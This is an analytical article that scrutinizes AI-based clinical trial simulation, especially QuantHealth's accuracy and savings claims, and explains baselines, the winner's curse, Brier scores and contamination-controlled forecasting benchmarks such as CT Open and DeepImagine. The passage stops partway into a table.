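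With d = 0.30, the trial needs 234 patients per arm. Suppose that 30% of patients get no benefit and the sponsor can identify and exclude them. The average effect among the rest is 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.43, and the trial needs only 115 per arm. The required number is proportional to 1/d², so excluding 30% of the patients cuts it by about half.

The sponsor now has to screen ten people to enrol seven, but it screens fewer in total, 329 instead of 468. That reduction depends on excluding the right people. The table shows what happens if the model still excludes 30% of patients but picks them less well.

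| Who the sponsor excludes | d among the rest | Enrolled for 90% power | Screened | Power with only 230 enrolled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.30 | 468 | 468 | 62% |
| Only patients who would not benefit | 0.43 | 230 | 329 | 90% |
| Half would not benefit, half would | 0.34 | 372 | 531 | 72% |
| A random 30% | 0.30 | 468 | 669 | 62% |

In the third row, the model is clearly better than chance, but the sponsor has to screen more people than if it had excluded nobody. The last column is more worrying, because a sponsor that trusts the model completely will enrol 230 patients and believe it has 90% power when it could have as little as 62%.

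Even with perfect selection, the smaller trial gives less information about safety. If a side effect affects one patient in 100, the chance of seeing at least one case is about 90% with 234 people on the drug and 69% with 115. The regulator may also approve the drug only for the kind of patient the trial enrolled.

Narrow criteria can slow recruitment so much that the sponsor has to abandon them. Precision for Medicine, a contractor that runs trials, described an early trial in an autoimmune disease that initially accepted only patients who had tried a single earlier therapy. The people most willing to join had usually tried more, and the sponsor relaxed the rule partway through. Real-world data can also show which exclusions a trial does not need. The Trial Pathfinder project found that broader criteria for cancer trials could double the number of eligible patients without raising new safety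 concerns.

Promising results in a subgroup often aren't repeated in later trials. IQVIA (2019), a company that runs trials and sells data to drug makers, described a cancer drug that seemed to prolong survival in one subgroup of a phase 2b trial. The phase 3 trial then produced "no meaningful results". IQVIA used this example to promote its own method for finding subgroups, but the pattern is well known in drug development.

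In *Optimizing Clinical Trial Protocols Using EHR-Derived Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2026), Li, Lee and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic used hospital records to revise the entry criteria of DAPA-HF, a completed trial of the drug dapagliflozin in 4,744 people with heart failure. In the trial, the death rate was 17% lower on the drug (a hazard ratio of 0.83). The Mayo records contained 8,865 suitable patients who had not taken dapagliflozin but only 149 who had. The hazard ratio for death in these records was 1.68, which would mean a higher death rate on the drug, but the uncertainty ranged from 0.83 to 3.41.

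Li and colleagues then estimated the drug's effect for each patient and used the estimates to set new entry rules. Among patients who met these rules, the hazard ratio was 0.175, a reduction in the death rate nearly five times as large as in the real trial. In a second group, selected by different rules, the drug seemed to double the death rate. They concluded that the overall result had hidden two opposite responses.

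A simpler explanation is that the records were misleading, perhaps because doctors gave dapagliflozin to sicker patients. The search would then have produced striking subgroups anyway. Li and colleagues kept a "beneficial" group only if the benefit was statistically significant, but they tested the groups in the same records they had used to find them. They acknowledge that repeated searching makes false positives more likely and that the groups need testing in other data. A sponsor that had adopted these rules before DAPA-HF would probably have excluded many patients whom the drug helps.

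### Why the best of 5,000 designs looks too good

Searching through designs creates the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose a sponsor simulates 5,000 designs, and every one of them has a true 40% chance of success. The estimates are imperfect, with independent random errors that have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Most estimates will fall between 30% and 50%, but the sponsor isn't interested in most of them. Among 5,000 draws from a normal distribution, the largest lies on average 3.68 standard deviations above the mean, so the best design will look as if it had a chance of about

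40% + 3.68 × 10 points ≈ 77%

The sponsor runs that trial and has a 40% chance of success, the same as with any of the others. Statisticians call this overestimate the winner's curse. It grows with the number of designs compared. The best of three such designs would score 48% on average, the best of 100 about 65%, and the best of 100,000 about 84%. Running each design through more simulated trials doesn't help, because the errors come from the model's predictions about the drug and the patients.

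In practice, the estimates tend to be wrong in the same direction, because the designs all test the same drug, often in many of the same patients. If four fifths of the error variance were common to all the designs, the best of 5,000 would score about 56%, instead of the 77% it would score if the errors were independent. The exaggeration would be smaller, but comparing designs could never reveal the common error, because a model that overestimates the drug does so in every design.

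Real designs also differ in quality, so the search can do some good. Shrinkage is a way to estimate how much. It pulls each estimate back towards the average, and the more of the variation comes from error, the harder it pulls:

corrected estimate = average + k × (estimate − average)

where k = (true variance) / (true variance + error variance). Suppose that true chances vary around 40% with a standard deviation of 5 points and that errors have a standard deviation of 10. Then k = 25 / (25 + 100) = 0.2, and a design that scored 80% has a corrected estimate of 48%. The search has still found a better design than average, but the improvement is 8 points and not 40. To use the formula, QuantHealth or its customer needs to know how large the model's errors usually are, which means comparing past forecasts with actual results.

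Another check is to score the chosen design with a second model that played no part in choosing it. Xing and colleagues did this for their AI system, which rewrites the protocols of failed trials to raise their probability of success, as estimated by a prediction model. Across 60 failed trials, the average probability rose by 7.4 points, and 34 of the rewritten protocols passed the threshold for predicted success. The researchers then scored the same protocols with HINT, an older model that one of them had helped to build, and found an average gain of 6.8 points. But for trials that had failed on safety, the gain was only 1.7 points with HINT, compared with 6.1 with the first model. Xing and colleagues attribute this partly to HINT's already high ratings of the original protocols, which left little room for improvement.

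However, HINT was poor at telling failed trials from successful ones. In the same paper, it scored between 0.51 and 0.56, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The two models also use the same kinds of information, as Xing and colleagues point out, so they could make the same mistakes. A second model is a useful check only if it predicts well and, ideally, was trained on different data.

It is better still to test the winning design on fresh data. A sponsor can set aside some patients' records before the search starts and use them only for this test. This guards against quirks in the records used for the search, but not against errors common to all the records, such as a missing measure of disease severity. Early results from the drug's own trials are more informative because they come from people who have taken it.

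In *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning*, Bigan proposed training a model on phase 2 patients and using it to simulate phase 3. Phase 2 trials can be small, so Bigan tested how well models learn from 50 patients or fewer. On average, two language models did better than conventional methods with so little data. But the tests involved predicting deaths from sepsis, the spread of stomach cancer and the type of leukaemia, not how much a drug would help.

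### QuantHealth's two published cases

In August 2024, QuantHealth described work for an unnamed drug company's respiratory team. The software simulated more than 5,000 versions of a protocol "within minutes", found more than 30 that were "positive", and selected the one with the highest predicted chance of success. QuantHealth did not explain what made a protocol positive. In the example above, where all 5,000 designs are equally good, about 31 would score over 65% by luck. Finding 30 "positive" designs among 5,000 is therefore no evidence that the search worked, though the example doesn't show that QuantHealth's 30 were lucky.

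QuantHealth valued the improvements at over $215 million:

| Reduction | Reported saving | Saving per unit |
|---|---|---|
| 11 months | $15 million | $1.4 million per month |
| 251 patients | $200 million | $797,000 per patient |
| 1.5 full-time staff | $385,000 | $257,000 per person |

The saving on time is believable. The consultancy PwC reported that one client saved about $2 million by enrolling patients two months faster, though PwC was advertising its own service.

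The figure for patients, which makes up 93% of the total, is very hard to believe. In the same announcement, QuantHealth put the cost of developing a drug at nearly $1 billion. About 1,250 patients at $797,000 each would cost that much, and a single phase 3 trial can enrol more. QuantHealth gave no breakdown, so the $200 million might include something other than the cost of treating and monitoring patients, such as sales from an earlier launch, but then the label is wrong. If each patient cost $50,000, the saving on patients would be $12.6 million and the total about $28 million, which would still be a good return on most software. A sponsor can redo the sum with its own cost per patient.

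All these savings also depend on the forecast. A trial can leave out 251 patients only if the drug's effect in the rest is as large as the model predicts. If the effect is smaller, the trial is more likely to miss a real benefit, and repeating it could cost more than the sponsor saved.

In the second case, which QuantHealth published in July 2025, one of the ten largest drug companies was planning a phase 2 trial of a first-in-class therapy for an autoimmune disease. The simulation identified a group of patients who were unlikely to respond, and the company redesigned the protocol around the rest. QuantHealth reported that this cut enrolment time by 15 months, saved $31.4 million and increased the predicted probability of success 2.8-fold.

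The $31.4 million figure is far more plausible than the $215 million one. Even if all of it came from the shorter enrolment, it would amount to $2.1 million per month, which is high but not absurd.

The 2.8-fold increase is a change in the model's own forecast, and QuantHealth gave neither the starting figure nor the final one. The original design must have scored below 36%, since a probability can't exceed 100%. The forecast could have risen from 10% to 28% or from 30% to 84%, and a sponsor would make very different decisions in those two cases. With the same number of patients, a rise from 30% to 84% would require the average effect to double, so about half of the original patients would have to be people who get no benefit from the drug.

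The number of patients probably fell, though. Narrower criteria leave fewer eligible people at each hospital, so for enrolment to finish 15 months sooner, the company must have made the trial considerably smaller, unless it added hospitals. A larger average effect allows a smaller trial or a higher chance of success. To justify a lot of both, the model has to predict a very large difference in effect between the patients included and those left out. It has to do this for a drug unlike any in the records, where it has the least relevant data to base predictions on.

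QuantHealth reported no result from either trial in these announcements, so both cases compare one forecast with another. In the autoimmune case, even a successful trial would not prove that excluding the predicted non-responders was right, because nobody would know how they would have done. The company that paid for the prediction could test it by also enrolling a smaller number of these patients, assigning them at random to drug or placebo, and judging the trial only on the predicted responders. This would reduce the $31.4 million saving.

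## Checking the claim of up to 90% accuracy

A sponsor that redesigns a trial around a simulation depends on the forecast being right. QuantHealth has given an accuracy figure every year since 2023. Every number below comes from the company or its executives.

| Date | Accuracy | Trials simulated | What the company said it predicts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | 86% | Not given | Trial outcomes | QuantHealth |
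| January 2024 | 86% | Not given | Trial outcomes, "on the binary endpoint metric" | QuantHealth |
| August 2024 | 85% overall; 88% in phase 2 and 83.2% in phase 3; 80% to 88% by disease area | Over 100 | Trial results | QuantHealth |
| July 2025 | Up to 90% | Over 350, including 110 of first-in-class drugs | Trial outcomes | QuantHealth |
| March 2026 | Up to 90% | Over 600 | Not specified | QuantHealth |
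| August 2026 | Up to 90% | Over 600 | Patient outcomes | MedCity News |

The four-point rise in QuantHealth's reported accuracy since 2023 may come from a change in what the company reports. Until August 2024, it gave an average. In July 2025 it switched to "up to 90 percent", which is presumably the score of its best group of trials. (The headline of that announcement dropped the "up to".) In 2024 the best groups scored 88% and the average was 85%, so the 2025 average could easily have been 85% again. G2's *Quanthealth Reviews*, a listing on a software review site, gives 85% for the 350 trials, though this may be an old figure.

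The best score is also partly luck when the groups are small. The 350 trials covered 23 therapeutic areas, an average of about 15 per area. If the model were right 85% of the time in every area, there would still be an 88% chance of a perfect score in at least one. Since QuantHealth claims 90% and not 100%, it probably used broader groups, but it has not said which.

The model could also be much less accurate for first-in-class drugs than its overall average suggests. If it was correct on 85% of all 350 trials and 90% of the 240 that did not involve first-in-class drugs, it would have been correct on only 74% of the 110 that did. QuantHealth has not published a separate figure for those 110 trials.

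Even the averages are imprecise. With 100 trials, an observed accuracy of 85% is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere between 77% and 91%. The phase 2 figure is less certain because it covers fewer trials. Between a quarter and a half of the trials must have been in phase 2 for 88% in phase 2 and 83.2% in phase 3 to average 85%. If 40 were in phase 2, the true accuracy for that phase could be between about 74% and 95%. These figures are therefore too imprecise to establish whether the model has improved since 2023, or whether it is better at phase 2 than at phase 3.

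### What counts as a correct prediction

The "binary endpoint metric" of January 2024 is the closest QuantHealth has come to defining accuracy. It most likely means that a forecast counts as correct if the model correctly predicted whether the trial would meet its primary endpoint. QuantHealth's product page, *Clinical Development*, likewise claims 85% accuracy "on the primary endpoint". But co-founder Arnon Horev told NoCamels in 2024 that the 85% refers to whether a drug will succeed or fail, which usually depends on several trials. In August 2026, Orr Inbar told MedCity News that the models predict patient outcomes with up to 90% accuracy.

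A model can predict patients' outcomes with high accuracy without using any information about the drug. If 10% of the people in a trial have a heart attack, a model that predicts no heart attack for anyone is correct for 90% of them. It also predicts no difference between the trial's two arms, whatever the drug does. The reporter may have paraphrased Inbar loosely, since Fierce Healthcare wrote only of "predictive accuracy" that month. A sponsor should still get the definition of accuracy in writing.

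The number of trials also needs a definition. Nobody can score a forecast until the trial has a result, and QuantHealth also simulates trials that its customers have not yet run. QuantHealth nearly doubled its count during 2025, and most of any planned trials it added then will not have results yet, because phase 2 and phase 3 trials usually take years. The 90% could therefore come from far fewer than 600 trials.

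The 600 probably also include results from two generations of software. In 2024, Frost & Sullivan described a separate model for each trial, and by then the company had checked its technology on more than 80 trials. Since May 2025, QuantHealth has had a single large model, LRDM v1.0. A buyer would get the new model, so a good record for the old ones would be only indirect evidence of its accuracy.

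### Comparing accuracy with a success rate

In August 2024, QuantHealth compared its 88% accuracy in phase 2 with the 28.9% of drugs that get through that phase, and described its own rate as "59.1 percent better". The first figure measures how often its predictions are right, while the second measures how often drugs succeed. Buntz (2024), in *QuantHealth's AI simulates 100+ clinical trials with 85% accuracy*, repeated the comparison as if the two measured the same thing.

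A fairer comparison is with a forecast that needs no model and always predicts the more common outcome. Since 28.9% of drugs get through phase 2, predicting failure every time is right 71.1% of the time. Most drugs succeed in phase 3, so predicting success every time is right 57.8% of the time. The table shows the accuracy of this forecast for every group in the 2024 announcement, using the success rates that QuantHealth quoted.

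| Group | QuantHealth's accuracy | Success rate | Accuracy of always predicting the commoner result | Advantage over that, in points | Advantage QuantHealth claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 2 | 88% | 28.9% | 71.1% | 16.9 | 59.1 |
| Phase 3 | 83.2% | 57.8% | 57.8% | 25.4 | 25.4 |
| Oncology | 88% | 29.7% | 70.3% | 17.7 | 58.3 |
| Respiratory | 84% | 31.4% | 68.6% | 15.4 | 52.6 |
| Gastroenterology | 83% | 41.6% | 58.4% | 24.6 | 41.4 |
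| Immune and inflammation | 80% | 42.2% | 57.8% | 22.2 | 37.8 |

QuantHealth's advantage is largest in Phase 3, which looked least impressive in the announcement, and smallest in the three groups where the company claimed the largest advantage.

These advantages would still be useful. In 1,000 phase 2 trials, always predicting failure would produce 289 mistakes, while a model with 88% accuracy would produce 120, or 58% fewer. If the accuracy figures hold up, QuantHealth's result is good, though the company advertised it poorly.

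The right baseline depends on the mix of trials QuantHealth tested, which it has not published. The share of phase 2 trials that meet their primary endpoint is probably higher than 28.9%. If it were 40%, always predicting failure would be right 60% of the time, and the advantage would grow to 28 points. But if 80% of the phase 2 trials in QuantHealth's test set had succeeded, always predicting success would be right 80% of the time, and the advantage would shrink to 8 points.

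For first-in-class drugs, the baseline could be at least as accurate as QuantHealth's predictions. In its July 2025 announcement, QuantHealth put the approval rate for such programmes in 2023 and 2024 at 8%, so predicting failure every time would be right 92% of the time, more than the claimed "up to 90 percent". The comparison is a little unfair to QuantHealth, because winning approval is harder than meeting the endpoint of one trial. Still, 90% accuracy for these drugs would mean little until QuantHealth showed how many of the 110 trials had succeeded.

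### Two models with the same accuracy

Even with the right baseline, accuracy doesn't show a sponsor how often a model wrongly predicts success and how often it wrongly predicts failure, because it counts both mistakes alike. For example, two models could both be 88% accurate on 1,000 phase 2 trials, of which 289 succeed and 711 fail. The balanced model is right about 88% of the successes and 88% of the failures. The cautious model predicts success only when the signs are very strong.

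| | Balanced model | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| Trials predicted to succeed | 340 | 177 |
| Of these, trials that do succeed | 254 (75%) | 173 (98%) |
| Trials predicted to fail | 660 | 823 |
| Of these, trials that would have succeeded | 35 (5%) | 116 (14%) |
| Total mistakes | 120 | 120 |

When the balanced model predicts success, it is wrong one time in four. The cautious model is almost never wrong when it predicts success, but it misses 116 of the 289 drugs that work. An optimistic model could catch all 289 successes but wrongly pass 120 failures. It would also be 88% accurate, and 71% of its predicted successes would be real.

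An investor picking a few drugs to back from a long list would do best with the cautious model. A small company with only one drug might prefer the balanced one, because a wrong prediction of failure could lead it to abandon a treatment that works.

A sponsor that abandons a drug when the model predicts failure will usually never learn whether the prediction was wrong, because it does not run the trial. Customers therefore mostly see how the predictions of success turn out. With the cautious model, they would see 98% of those come true and might be delighted with it, without knowing about the 116 drugs it missed. The only way to count such misses is to make forecasts for trials that go ahead regardless.

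The difference matters even more when successes are rare. If 8% of trials succeed and a model correctly predicts 90% of the successes and 90% of the failures, it will predict 164 successes in 1,000 trials, of which only 72 are real. A first-in-class drug that the model predicts will succeed would then have about a 44% chance of success, which is much higher than the original 8% but far below the advertised 90%.

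### The evidence behind the figures

QuantHealth's account of its testing is reasonable, if limited. According to Frost & Sullivan, the company first checks that the training data represent the right patients, then that the model behaves sensibly and its numbers are accurate. It then compares simulations with actual trials, both past and ongoing. Horev told NoCamels that the company ran blind tests on drugs already on the market and simulated trials whose results had not yet come out. QuantHealth showed the results to drug companies, and Horev called this "a great sales tool" as well as a way for the company to test itself.

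Tests on marketed drugs are the weaker kind of evidence. These drugs reached the market because they succeeded in trials, and the health records contain patients who took them. Suppose that half of 100 test trials involved marketed drugs and that 45 of those 50 succeeded, while the other 50 were ordinary phase 2 trials without results. Predicting success for every marketed drug and failure for all the others would be right about 81 times in 100, which is close to QuantHealth's 85% and requires no simulation. Horev did not explain who was blind to what. If QuantHealth's staff did not know which drug they were testing, they could not have applied this rule by hand, but a model might have done something similar if it could tell from the records that people were already taking the drug.

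Forecasts made before a result comes out are much more convincing. On its product page, QuantHealth claims 85% accuracy for such forecasts, made without any data from the sponsor. However, Horev gave the same figure for the blind tests and the advance forecasts combined. Forecasts about new drugs should be harder than tests on marketed ones, so it would be odd for both to be equally accurate. QuantHealth may have presented the combined figure as the accuracy of its advance forecasts alone.

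The page also omits the number of forecasts. An accuracy of 85% could mean that QuantHealth got 17 out of 20 right, but someone who predicted failure for 20 ordinary phase 2 trials would have about a one in eight chance of doing at least as well. Predicting failure for 100 such trials would almost never give 85 or more correct forecasts.

#### IMvoke010

The page names one example, the phase 3 trial IMvoke010. It tested whether atezolizumab, an immunotherapy made by Roche, helps people with head and neck cancer who have finished their initial treatment but are at high risk of the cancer returning or getting worse. QuantHealth shows a graph of its simulated results beside a graph of the actual results.

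The trial failed. After two years, 67.4% of the 203 patients on atezolizumab were alive and their cancer had not returned or progressed, compared with 63.8% of the 203 on placebo, according to Oncology Nursing News' *Atezolizumab After Definitive Local Therapy Fails to Improve Survival in HNSCC*. The difference was not statistically significant. James (2025), in *Tecentriq Falls Short of Primary Endpoint in IMvoke010 Trial*, also reported no significant gain in overall survival.

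QuantHealth gives no date for its simulation, so readers cannot judge whether it really predicted this result. The investigators analysed data collected up to 17 September 2023 and presented them at the 2024 annual meeting of the American Association for Cancer Research. Roche summarised the findings for patients in *Summary of Clinical Trial Results* (2024). *Atezolizumab in High-Risk Locally Advanced Squamous Cell Carcinoma* (Haddad, Fayette and colleagues, 2025), the full paper, appeared in the medical journal JAMA in March 2025. A simulation run in early 2023 would have been a forecast, but one run in the summer of 2024 would have come after the results were presented.

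Predicting a miss was also not very hard. With 203 patients in each arm, the difference at two years has a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way. A model that predicted no effect from atezolizumab would have forecast a miss, and so would one that predicted a six-point benefit, because a trial of this size would probably have failed to detect it. Both forecasts would count as correct on the binary metric. The graphs are therefore better evidence than the accuracy figure, because they let readers compare the predicted and actual results in each arm.

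Atezolizumab was already on sale for other cancers, so patient records could show how people respond to it. That makes this what Inbar calls "the easy version" of the task. QuantHealth also chose this example from more than 100 trials, enough that even a mediocre model would have at least one good-looking graph.

#### Publications and outside checks

Inbar told Drug Discovery and Development early on that the burden of proof was on QuantHealth. In July 2025, the company announced that third-party validation was under way with drug companies and through external peer review. It repeated the claim of up to 90% accuracy in its March 2026 announcement without mentioning those checks. Buntz reviewed the public evidence in April 2026 and found that independent peer-reviewed validation "remains limited" and that most of what QuantHealth cited was commercial success.

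In *AI companies run virtual human drug trials*, an October story for Reuters, Beasley (2026) reported that QuantHealth has since published simulations of trials of cholesterol drugs and of treatments for ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease. Beasley did not give the results or say where the simulations were published. A buyer should ask for both studies, because a publication that names its trials lets outsiders check the forecasts against the trials' actual results. The buyer should also check which endpoint the cholesterol study used, because it is usually much easier to predict whether a drug lowers cholesterol than whether it prevents heart attacks. Even published studies would not be independent if QuantHealth's own staff chose the trials and ran the simulations.

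The company's best argument is that its customers have seen more evidence than the public has. QuantHealth counts 12 of the 20 largest drug companies as clients. New customers often begin with a pilot of three to six months in which QuantHealth has to prove the technology, and the company told Frost & Sullivan in 2024 that six out of seven customers had continued. Drug companies have plenty of unpublished trial results to test a vendor against, and their statisticians are hard to fool. Inbar also cited his experience when he defended the "any patient" promise to Buntz: "That's bold, but I've been doing it for years now."

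Keeping six customers out of seven is some evidence in the tool's favor, since one that failed badly in pilots would have trouble doing so. But seven customers is a very small sample, and a large drug company can renew a contract because the software is useful for finding patients or comparing protocols, even if its forecasts are only fair. None of the 12 companies has endorsed an accuracy figure in QuantHealth's announcements.

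Confidentiality partly explains why QuantHealth has not published its forecasts, since a sponsor has good reasons to keep a forecast about its own drug private, especially an unfavourable one. But it doesn't explain why QuantHealth has not listed the forecasts it made without sponsor data. Those belong to QuantHealth, and the results of many of the trials must be public by now. A table with each trial's registration number, the date of the forecast, the prediction and the result would fit on a few pages and would do more for the company's credibility than another 250 simulations. The Danish start-up BioinvestGPT did something similar when it gave Reuters its forecasts for several trials before the results were known.

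### What a buyer should ask

QuantHealth could answer most of these questions from its own files, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary.

1. Of the 600 simulated trials, how many have a result? How many of those succeeded, and how many of the successes and of the failures did the model predict correctly? These few numbers are enough to work out the accuracy, the baseline and the share of predicted successes that were real.
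2. Who decided whether a trial counted as a success? Some trials have two primary endpoints and meet only one, and others stop early because too few patients enrol.
3. Which forecasts did QuantHealth record before the results came out, and can anyone outside the company confirm the dates? An email to a customer would do.
4. Did the company leave any trials out of the count, for example because the data were too thin or because it reran the simulation after a poor first attempt? QuantHealth refers to trials it has "successfully" simulated, which invites the question of what happened to the rest.
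5. How accurate is the version on sale now, without the results of older models?
6. How many of the scored trials were in the buyer's disease, and how many tested first-in-class drugs? If there were only four or five, the percentage is close to meaningless and the buyer should go through the trials one by one.
7. How far off were the predicted effects? For each trial, QuantHealth should be able to show the predicted and the actual result in both arms. A sponsor that plans to use the software to set the number of patients needs this more than it needs the accuracy figure.
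8. Who did the outside validation announced in July 2025, has it finished, and may the buyer speak to them without QuantHealth in the room?

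## Testing a trial predictor fairly

Even if QuantHealth answered those questions well, it would still have run the tests itself. A safer test would have the software forecast trials whose results nobody knows yet, under rules set by someone else.

The tester first defines success and fixes the list of trials, such as every phase 2 and phase 3 trial due to report in the next six months. The vendor then can't drop a trial because the forecast looks weak, and nobody can argue later over whether a trial that met one of its two primary endpoints succeeded.

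The tester then removes any trial if information about its result reached the model before the prediction. Such leakage is hard to rule out with language models, which learn from vast amounts of text. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), an analysis of AI forecasts on prediction-market questions, warns that a model may simply repeat a result from its training data. Leakage can also make newer models look better than older ones, because the newer models' training data include more recent news.

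Splitting the trials by date removes much of the problem. Insilico Medicine trained its predictor inClinico on trials from 1995 to 2017 and tested it on results from 2018 to 2021, according to Clinical Research News' *AI-Powered inClinico Aims To Solve The Phase 2-To-3 Transition Problem* (2023). But developers who can look up the results of the test trials can keep adjusting a model until it scores well. Aliper, one of inClinico's developers, said tests on past trials were not enough to validate it.

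The vendor should therefore send its forecasts to an outside tester, who records the date. The forecasts should be probabilities, because a plain "yes" could mean 51% or 95%, which would lead a sponsor to very different decisions. Once the results are out, the tester scores the forecasts and scores some simple alternatives the same way. One alternative is to forecast the base rate every time, as *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026) did in a test on hospital patients.

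The base rate has to measure the same outcome as the prediction. The 28.9% figure for phase 2 is the share of drugs that moved on to the next phase, not the share of trials that met their endpoints. In *DeepImagine*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that 49.55% of 14,451 recent phase 2 and phase 3 trials with posted results had met their primary objectives.

### Calibration and the Brier score

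A forecaster is well calibrated if the trials it gives a 30% chance succeed about 30% of the time. But if 28.9% of phase 2 trials succeed, forecasting 28.9% for every one is perfectly calibrated and doesn't help a sponsor choose between them. A useful forecaster also has to discriminate, which means giving higher probabilities to the trials that succeed than to those that fail.

The Brier score reflects both. It is the average squared gap between the forecasts and what happened:

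Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of trials, pᵢ is the forecast probability for trial i, and oᵢ is 1 if that trial succeeds and 0 if it fails. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and lower is better. With a forecast of 28.9% for every trial, each success adds (1 − 0.289)² = 0.5055 and each failure adds 0.289² = 0.0835. If 28.9% of the trials succeed, the average is

0.289 × 0.5055 + 0.711 × 0.0835 ≈ 0.205

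A phase 2 model that scores above 0.205 on such trials is worse than having no model and knowing the base rate.

The table shows how some other forecasts would score on 1,000 phase 2 trials with 289 successes. The weak model splits the trials into halves with success rates of 40% and about 18%. The strong model correctly predicts 88% of the successes and 88% of the failures, which matches the accuracy QuantHealth reported for phase 2 in 2024.

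| Forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 0% for every trial | 0.289 |
| 50% for every trial | 0.250 |
| 28.9% for every trial | 0.205 |
| Weak model, forecasting 90% or 10% | 0.321 |
| Weak model, forecasting 40% or 18% | 0.193 |
| Strong model, forecasting 100% or 0% | 0.120 |
| Strong model, forecasting 75% or 5% | 0.097 |

The weak model sorts the trials equally well in both of its rows. But when it is overconfident, it does worse than someone who forecasts 50% for every trial.

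Recent language models can fail in a similar way. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, when asked for probabilities based on scientific evidence, discriminated better than chance but had worse Brier scores than a constant forecast of 50%. The main cause was poor calibration, mostly underconfidence. Further training improved the best Brier score to 0.177. The gain in calibration carried over to other scientific fields but the gain in discrimination did not, so a vendor's good results in one disease may not hold in another.

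### CT Open

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) set up a public forecasting contest for clinical trials, described in *CT Open*. The team, from the University of California San Diego and the publisher Elsevier, planned four rounds a year. Entrants may use any method or data but must submit their forecasts before a three-month window opens. The organisers score only the forecasts for trials whose results first become public during that window.

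The difficult part is making sure that no result was public before the cutoff date. A registry may post results years after they first appeared in an obscure article or a company's financial statement. CT Open's software starts with more than 10,000 trials and discards those with no results anywhere on the web, which leaves about 2,000. Two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, then search for any results published before the cutoff, including interim and partial ones. The software removes a trial if either model finds such a result, or if neither finds a result from after the cutoff.

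A second search looks for the remaining trials by title, registry number and a query written by GPT-5, and also searches medical databases. The software works out when each page appeared and uses the earliest date if it finds several. GPT-5 then checks whether the page is about the same trial and, in a separate step, whether it reports a result.

Wang and colleagues searched Embase, a subscription database that includes conference abstracts, for every trial that passed, and found no earlier results. A researcher also searched by hand for results from 50 randomly chosen trials, reading over 200 web pages for each, and found no earlier results for 49 of them. For the other, the lead investigator had posted a blurry photograph on LinkedIn of a conference poster that seemed to show partial results, and the team dropped the trial. Wang and colleagues put the accuracy of the process at 98% or more,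 which is slightly optimistic because 49 out of 50 is compatible with a true rate as low as 89%.

The team released two test sets from 2025 along with the contest. It reported balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a model predicts correctly. A model that always predicts success scores 50%, however common success is.

| | Winter 2025 | Summer 2025 |
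|---|---|---|
| Cutoff date | 31 January 2025 | 31 August 2025 |
| Trials | 314 | 240 |
| Questions | 605 | 857 |
| Questions on whether a trial met an endpoint | 80 (82.5% met) | 146 (74.7% met) |
| Best balanced accuracy on these | 81.9%, Claude Opus 4.5 | 67.8%, a small neural network |
| Questions on whether a treatment was significantly better than the control | 470 (63.6% yes) | 662 (60.4% yes) |
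| Best balanced accuracy on these | 71.9%, GPT-5 | 74.1%, Claude Opus 4.5 |

(The remaining questions allowed three answers, including "no difference". That was correct for 46 of the 49 in the summer set, so those scores mean little.)

The language models in the table were given the results of about 15 similar completed trials, which usually improved their scores slightly. Older methods were competitive with them. On the summer endpoint questions, the small neural network beat both GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which scored about 58% without those trial results. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may do better.

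Claude Opus 4.5's winter score may partly reflect memorized results, because its training data run to August 2025, well after the winter cutoff. Without help, its balanced accuracy on endpoint questions fell from 80% in winter to 58% in summer. Wang and colleagues present its weaker summer performance as a reason to keep renewing the test. But GPT-5, which they did not flag as contaminated, fell almost as far, from 78% to 58%. Luck could explain part of the drop, because the winter set had only 14 endpoints that trials missed, and each one changes balanced accuracy by 3.6 points.

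### DeepImagine

Much of the same team built DeepImagine, which did considerably better on the summer questions. It starts from a similar completed trial and changes one thing at a time until the old trial matches the new one. Suppose 30% of patients in an earlier heart failure trial were hospitalized. The language model first estimates how that figure would change with the new trial's number of patients, then its drug, then its endpoint and finally its entry criteria. The system does this for both arms, starting from up to seven earlier trials, and averages the results. The model then predicts whether the difference between the arms would be statistically significant.

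Zheng and colleagues reported macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for successful and failed trials. The F1 score for successes combines the share of predicted successes that succeeded with the share of successful trials that the model predicted correctly. The score for failures is calculated the same way.

| System, on 701 yes-or-no questions | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| HINT, an older neural network | 55.6 |
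| GPT-5, asked directly | 69.4 |
| GPT-5, shown similar trials | 72.4 |
| GPT-5 with DeepImagine, starting from one trial | 76.2 |
| GPT-5 with DeepImagine, starting from seven trials | 80.8 |
| Small models trained for DeepImagine | 81.2 |

A score of 81.2 here means that roughly 82% of the answers were right, while always answering "yes" would be right 63% of the time. GPT-5 scored only 75.8 when it worked through the steps seven times from the same earlier trial, so most of the benefit comes from using different trials.

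The result is impressive, but the researchers already had the answers to this test set when they developed the system. They could have chosen settings, such as the order of the four changes, that happened to suit the test set. A good score in a live round of CT Open would be stronger evidence. The method also depends on finding similar earlier trials, which may be hard for a first-in-class drug.

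### Hiding the drug from the model

Even without a leak, a model can forecast a trial correctly while relying little on information about the drug. For example, it may know how often patients with ulcerative colitis usually respond, or how large the placebo effect tends to be. In *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?* (November 2026), Koyun measured how much of a model's accuracy depends on knowing which drug the trial tests.

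Koyun took completed phase 2 and phase 3 trials from the US registry ClinicalTrials.gov and extracted 9,996 comparisons between a treatment arm and a control arm, from 7,207 trials. Each model had to predict the size of the difference between the arms, once with the full description of the trial and once without anything that named or described the treatment. The second version still included the disease, the entry criteria, the endpoint and whether the control was a placebo. Koyun then calculated

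interventional skill = 1 − (squared error with the drug shown) / (squared error with the drug hidden)

A score of zero means knowing the drug made no difference. Even an ideal model could not reach 1, because chance affects every trial's result. Koyun put the maximum at 0.82 to 0.87.

The main test used 878 comparisons from 655 trials with results posted in 2023 or later. The middle columns of the table show the fraction by which each model reduced squared error, compared with predicting the same average difference for every trial.

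| Model | Drug hidden | Drug shown | Interventional skill |
|---|---|---|---|
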